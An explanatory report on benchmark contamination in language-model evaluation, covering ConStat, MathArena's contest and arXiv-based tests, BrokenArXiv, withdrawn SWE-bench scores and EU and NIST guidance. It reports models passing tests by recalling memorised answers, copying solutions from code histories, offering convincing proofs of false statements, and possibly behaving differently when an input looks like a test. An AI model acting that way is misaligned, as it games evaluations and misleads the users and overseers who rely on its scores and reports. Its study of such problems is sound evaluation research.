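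Two other results support this reading. Phi-2 showed no significant inflation on new questions in GSM8K's own format. A model that had memorised the test should have done badly on those too. Other small models with similar training also had large gaps between GSM8K and MathQA, including 39 points for InternLM 2's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The same doubt applies to the leaderboard models' 29 points on GSM8K. Their 22 points on ARC-Challenge are harder to explain this way, because that comparison used another set of science questions.

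### MathArena: testing on new exams

ConStat used a language model to write its new questions, which made them easy to produce but leaves doubts about how closely they match the originals. Mathematics contests are an alternative source, because their organisers write difficult problems every year, check that they are original, and keep them secret until the contest. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, describes a public leaderboard that uses these problems. The second version of the paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems.

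After a contest, the team copies the problems into a standard template and checks them for errors. It then runs current models as soon as it can, using each developer's recommended settings. It doesn't tune them further, because adjusting the settings until the score improves would be another form of selection. Each model attempts each problem four times, and its score is the average over all attempts. A program compares the final answers with the official ones, and a language model checks the program's results. If the results differ, a person decides. For contests that require proofs, two human judges mark each solution without knowing which model wrote it.

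The leaderboard also shows a warning sign beside any model that came out after the contest, since its developer could have trained on the problems. This matters more as a contest ages. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% on the February 2025 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The model came out in January, so its training data could not have included the published exam. Grok 4 scored 90.8% on the same exam but came out in July, so comparing the two scores means comparing a clean result with a possibly contaminated one.

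### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Annual contests also let researchers check older scores. Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's results on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with its results on AIME 2025. The two exams may differ in difficulty, so the team used human contestants' scores as a baseline, much as ConStat uses reference models. If students at a given percentile scored 65% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 65% in 2024.

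Most models scored 10 to 20 points above this expectation on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family, scored nearly 60 points above it. The team made the same comparison for HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and found much smaller gaps. The team suggests that HMMT is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

Unlike a comparison with ConStat's reference models, a comparison with human contestants can reveal inflation that all the models share. But people and models find different things hard. In the 2025 contests, models averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics, so a change in the mix of topics could move most models away from the human line without any leak. The small gaps on HMMT make it less likely that human comparisons are generally misleading for models, but one year's AIME could still have been unusual.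 With 30 problems in each exam, a 10-point gap for a single model is also weak evidence.

A model can have a score inflated by 15 points and still be very good at mathematics. On the new AIME, o3-mini did slightly better than the top 1% of human participants, who scored 84.4%. The first version of the paper also includes a 2025 Stanford tournament whose organisers had not yet released the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.7% there, compared with 77.0% for the top 1% of participants.

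A new exam can also contain problems that resemble older ones. The team used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles its findings, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 questions. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 questions on AIME 2025, mostly on question-and-answer sites, and for one on HMMT. Most were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues conclude that they did not affect the overall results.

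### From school contests to research papers

Within a year, the leading models could solve nearly all the problems in contests that ask only for a final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), published by the MathArena team in May, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. Such tests no longer distinguish the best models from one another, although they remain useful for smaller ones. Of the tests in the original paper, the team actively maintains only Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming problems with a new one added each week.

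Its main replacement for final-answer contests is ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn each month from mathematics papers that researchers posted on the arXiv website the month before. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the abstracts and turns suitable results into questions with a single checkable answer, producing about 200 candidates. It then applies several filters:

- The question must make sense without the paper. If the abstract omits a necessary condition, the model adds it from the full text.
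- The answer must not be guessable from earlier work that the paper cites. Otherwise a model could succeed by recalling a well-known conjecture.
- The paper must not mention using AI in the research.
- The authors must have published in the field before, which reduces the risk that the "correct" answer comes from a faulty paper.

A member of the team reviews the remaining questions, and about 30 a month pass. The team checks these again after running the models, because the models' answers sometimes reveal that a question is ambiguous. Models are not allowed to search the web during the test, because they could find the answers in public papers. This makes the test less realistic, since a mathematician who uses a model for research would normally let it search.

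GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the 103 questions from January to April 2026. Progress on written proofs was even faster. The best model available before the 2025 US olympiad scored just under 5% on it, while GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad. The platform also includes BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models claim to prove false statements.

Across all the platform's tests, the best model's average rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. Part of this comparison is an estimate, because the team did not run every model on every test. It fills the gaps with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model m answers question q correctly is

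p = σ(α_q (θ_m − d_q)),

where θ_m is the model's ability, d_q is the question's difficulty, and α_q describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The team fits these values to the answers it has and uses them to predict the rest. A simpler version of the formula gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99. That supports the order of the models more than it supports the exact size of the rise. Several of the tests also date from 2025, before GPT-5.5 existed, so some contamination in the later average is possible.

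Scores have continued to climb. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists two runs of Claude Opus 5 on the 49-question ArXivMath set for June 2026, at 91.3% and 90.8%. If each run made four attempts per question, the difference is one answer out of 196. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 24 July, so under MathArena's rule these results would carry a warning sign.

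### Small tests and constant upkeep

Scores on new exams are imprecise because the exams are short. A typical contest has 30 problems, which gives 120 answers at four attempts each. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points. GPT-5 had the highest score on AIME 2025, at 95%, but its true rank could have been anywhere from first to ninth. A month of ArXivMath has about as many questions as a typical contest.

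Even these margins are too narrow for predicting a model's score on next year's exam. They describe how much the score would change if the model attempted the same problems again, and they treat its four attempts at each problem as independent. A prediction must also allow for the choice of problems. In the extreme case, where a model either always solves a given problem or always fails it, the extra attempts add no information and the margin at a score of 50% is about 18 points. Rankings are more stable than these margins suggest. In the first version of the paper, model rankings on AIME, HMMT and the Stanford tournament had pairwise correlations above 0.97, although the correlation between HMMT and a fourth contest was lower, at 0.82.

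The team also has to keep finding harder exams, because few annual contests still challenge the best models. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues predicted that final-answer contests might be used up by 2026. The team then built a harder set called Apex from problems that four leading models had failed on every attempt. It had to discard half of a 24-problem draft because the questions were flawed, and by May 2026 the best score on the remaining 12 was 80%. Some of the four models' failures will have been bad luck, so Apex makes those models look worse than they are, which is the reverse of the leaderboard's selection problem. Testing can also be expensive. GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per answer on the first edition of a test that requires computer-checked proofs of research results, and the team updates that test only every three months.

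### Public or private questions

The main alternative is to keep the questions secret, as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam do. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects. A secret test can stay the same for years, so researchers can compare old and new models on identical questions with less concern that the newer ones trained on them. MathArena publishes its problems after use, so each set gives an uncontaminated result only for models that already exist when it is published.

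Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify results on a private test, and that its owners can give some companies access and not others, citing FrontierMath's arrangement with OpenAI. Private tests are also expensive to create. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions, while the first version of the MathArena paper reports about $2,000 in fees for running the models, excluding development costs. The two figures cover different things because MathArena gets its problems free from contest organisers, which is much of its appeal. Openness also lets anyone read a model's answers and spot mistakes in the marking.

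Keeping questions secret has not kept them difficult for much longer. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. OpenAI then reported 98% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath can hardly explain the whole rise, since Anthropic's models improved almost as much. Leaked questions are also a poor explanation for the general trend, because scores rose steeply both on secret problems and on problems drawn from papers only weeks old.

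## What contaminated scores mean for safety and policy claims

An inflated mathematics score may lead someone to choose the wrong model. When developers and regulators use scores to judge risk, the harm depends on what the test measures. Inflated scores on tests of ability, such as programming or hacking, make a model look more advanced or more dangerous than it is, while inflated scores on tests of honesty, or of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, make it look safer.

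Overestimating a dangerous ability is usually less serious than underestimating it, because it leads to unnecessary precautions, but it can also hide a real change. If an older model's hacking score came partly from memorised answers, a newer model that earns the same score by skill will look no more dangerous. There is some evidence that models have memorised answers to such tests. Anthropic had reported a "zero to one" moment in its models' ability to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a computer system to find a hidden string. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken challenges by producing memorised answers, a finding by the research organisation Transluce. It is unclear how much of the reported progress this explains.

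### How training can inflate an honesty score

One of the four benchmarks in the lab's February 2024 experiment was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Dekoninck and colleagues trained Phi-2 on half of its questions and got these results:

| TruthfulQA questions in the training data | Score on the used half (%) | Score on the unused half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 42.4 |
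| Original wording, once | 63.5 | 54.2 |
| Original wording, five times | 91.4 | 58.6 |
| Reworded, once | 53.7 | 46.8 |
| Reworded, five times | 60.1 | 43.8 |

The model scored 91.4% on the half of the questions that were reworded for its training, but got four in ten of the other half wrong. Five rounds of training on the reworded questions raised its score by 16.5 points on the first half and by only 1.4 points on the second. It had learned particular answers and was hardly more truthful in general, so the 91.4% score is poor evidence that it rarely repeats popular myths.

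The leaderboard community's favourite detector flags contamination at 0.85, but it gave only 0.80 for the model trained five times on the original wording. It gave 0.41 for both the model trained on reworded questions and the clean model. Rewording the test also did little to offset contamination. On fresh paraphrases, the model trained on the original wording scored 89.9%, compared with 51.2% for the clean model.

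The original wording also raised the score on the unused half by 16 points. The model may have become somewhat more truthful, or it may have learned a pattern in the test, such as that the popular answer is usually wrong. Only a different honesty test could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Benchmarks in law and official guidance

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with technical tools that include benchmarks. In practice, the amount of computation used in training often decides the matter, because regulators presume a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission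 can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, training data, training computation and benchmark results.

None of these provisions mentions contamination. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, comes closest to setting a standard. It calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. A regulator could reject a contaminated score on that ground, but these provisions don't explicitly require the provider to check for contamination.

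Two studies published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre would give benchmarks a larger role. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a diverse set of existing benchmarks by principal component analysis, which reduces many scores to a few numbers that capture most of the variation between models. A leak on one benchmark would have little effect on this measure, but training on many public tests would raise it. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes safety benchmarks as an additional trigger for the stricter rules. Contamination might then bring a model under those rules by inflating its capability score, or help keep it out by inflating its safety score.

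In 2024, the SRI Lab and its partners released COMPL-AI, a suite that translates the EU AI Act's requirements into benchmarks a developer can run. Many of these are existing public tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and the lab's own experiment showed that a developer can train for both. A good result on these tests is strong evidence only if someone has also checked for contamination.

More explicit advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network tells outside evaluators to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark, since training on a test's contents or format can raise the score. It suggests keeping the questions or answers private, but the guidance doesn't require evaluators to estimate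 the inflation or report any check for it.

The network is stricter about inflation that evaluators cause themselves. Evaluators who tune prompts and settings to improve a score should use one part of the test for tuning, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and report only the score on questions kept aside. Otherwise the result will be too high even if nothing has leaked, much like the scores of models that developers selected by leaderboard rank.

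This guidance builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in early 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that addresses contamination directly by testing volunteered models on private data. Its first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover honesty or dangerous abilities.

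Providers can also follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show they meet their duties under the Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that test results carry over to real-world conditions, so a contaminated score should fail this requirement.

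The Code normally requires providers to obtain an independent outside evaluation, but the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. That judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark results. An inflated capability score for the older model could therefore allow a more capable new model to match it and avoid the outside evaluation.

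### Scores that developers have withdrawn

In February 2026, OpenAI decided to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after models from three companies had reproduced parts of the benchmark from memory. The decision also concerned safety, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks.

The benchmark had faulty tasks as well as leaks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task description left out, such as the name of a particular function. If none of the faulty tasks could be solved without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, compared with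 the best score at the time of 80.9%.

Leaked knowledge helped models solve tasks despite these faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's history. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, but did not estimate how many points this exposure added.

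OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted that advice too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of faulty tasks rather than leaks. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and warns that such flaws can distort safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe to release. Most of the faults make scores too low, but some tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if OpenAI's estimate is right, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

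According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past code changes. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from leaks into training data. Solution contamination can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so a release-date rule like MathArena's does not prevent it.

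### Scores that are too low

A badly run test can also understate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous error when the test concerns an ability such as hacking. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes several such mistakes by the MathArena team. On the Project Euler programming problems, the team first limited models to 20 tool calls per problem, for uses such as running code. A user suggested that this was holding some open models back. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The original test was fair in the narrow sense that all models faced the same limit, but it partly measured how well they could solve problems with few tool calls.

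Much smaller details also caused errors. The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on a set of hard contest problems until the team switched on a setting that the software marked as obsolete. The team tries to catch such errors by first reproducing the developer's published results. It had reproduced Claude's nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, but that test was evidently too easy to expose the fault.

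The EU Code addresses this error in Appendix 3.2. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix as requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning methods that bring out a model's full ability. The effort should match what people who might misuse the model could manage. Possible measures include more computing time, better tools and prompts, and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on tasks very similar to the test can inflate the score, so the evaluator needs to keep the final questions separate here too.

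Faulty testing can look like contamination. If a technical fault lowers only the tested model's score on the reference benchmark, ConStat will predict too low a score for the original benchmark and report inflation that does not exist. The correction for difficulty does not help, because it is based on other models that did not have the fault.

### BrokenArXiv: a reliability test with new questions

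MathArena's BrokenArXiv uses new questions to test reliability. Each month, Gemini 3.1 Pro changes results from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers into plausible statements that contradict the originals. For example, it may restate a conjecture that the paper disproves. About 50 of 300 candidates pass the automatic filters and a human check. Models then receive the instruction "Try to prove the following statement."

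A model gets full marks for pointing out that the statement is false or stating that it cannot prove it, usually half marks for changing the statement without saying so, and none for presenting a proof of the statement as given. Another language model does the marking, which is easier than marking ordinary proofs because any claimed proof of the false statement must be wrong.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports these results from May 2026, alongside scores on ArXivMath, which draws on the same kind of papers:

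| Model | BrokenArXiv (%) | ArXivMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 58.0 |

The models are much closer in mathematical ability than in reliability, so a capability score would be a poor substitute for this test. The differences in reliability are also too large to be explained by the small sample of 87 statements.

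A model with a low score may still be able to recognise some false statements. On the March 2026 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% under the usual instruction, but it rejected 60.7% of the false statements when the team asked it to decide whether each statement was true or false. Guessing would score 50% on that version, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The model also accepted 81.3% of the true statements, which suggests a general tendency to agree. Letting it criticise and revise its proofs raised its score on the original task to 34.8%, but the models in this experiment mostly tried to repair the proof instead of checking whether the claim was true.

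BrokenArXiv measures how models respond when a user asks for a proof of a claim that may be false. The MathArena team acknowledges that this does not directly measure reliability in mathematical research, but defends it as a useful proxy because people without the relevant expertise do make such requests and may believe a convincing but wrong proof.

Another weakness is that every statement in the main test is false, so a model that declined to prove anything would score 100%. A developer could train for that behaviour without seeing the questions, much as Phi-2 may have learned the pattern of TruthfulQA. Mixing in true statements, as the team did in its true-or-false version, would expose such a model.

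### What ConStat and new questions could add

ConStat could in principle estimate how many points of each model's SWE-bench Verified score came from contamination, a figure missing from OpenAI's account of the benchmark. That would require a comparable set of new programming tasks. As SWE-Bench Pro showed, such tasks are hard to write without faults, and faults that affect some models more than others would distort the estimate.

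For an honesty test like TruthfulQA, an evaluator could write new questions about other misconceptions and compare a model's scores on the two sets. This should reveal contamination in the Phi-2 model trained five times on reworded questions, because its scores barely rose on the half of the benchmark left out of training. It would reveal only part of the effect in the model trained five times on the original wording. About a third of that model's 48-point gain also appeared on unused questions, and ConStat's sample-specific test would not count that part as contamination. A benchmark-specific test might count it, if a suitable second honesty benchmark existed.

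ConStat's 95% lower bound, the statistic the lab emphasised, helps to show that a score is inflated. A low value does not show that the score is sound, because a small or noisy test will often produce one for a contaminated model. A regulator who wants assurance that inflation is small would therefore need an upper bound. The same redrawn estimates give one, 2δ̂ − q₀.₀₅, where q₀.₀₅ is the value that only 5% of them fall below. This bound is still relative to the reference models, so it cannot show on its own that a model meets an absolute safety threshold.

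The International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Neither ConStat nor new questions can solve this problem, which affects some safety tests. A model that refuses harmful requests only when the input looks like a test could do equally well on old and new questions, so ConStat would find no inflation.
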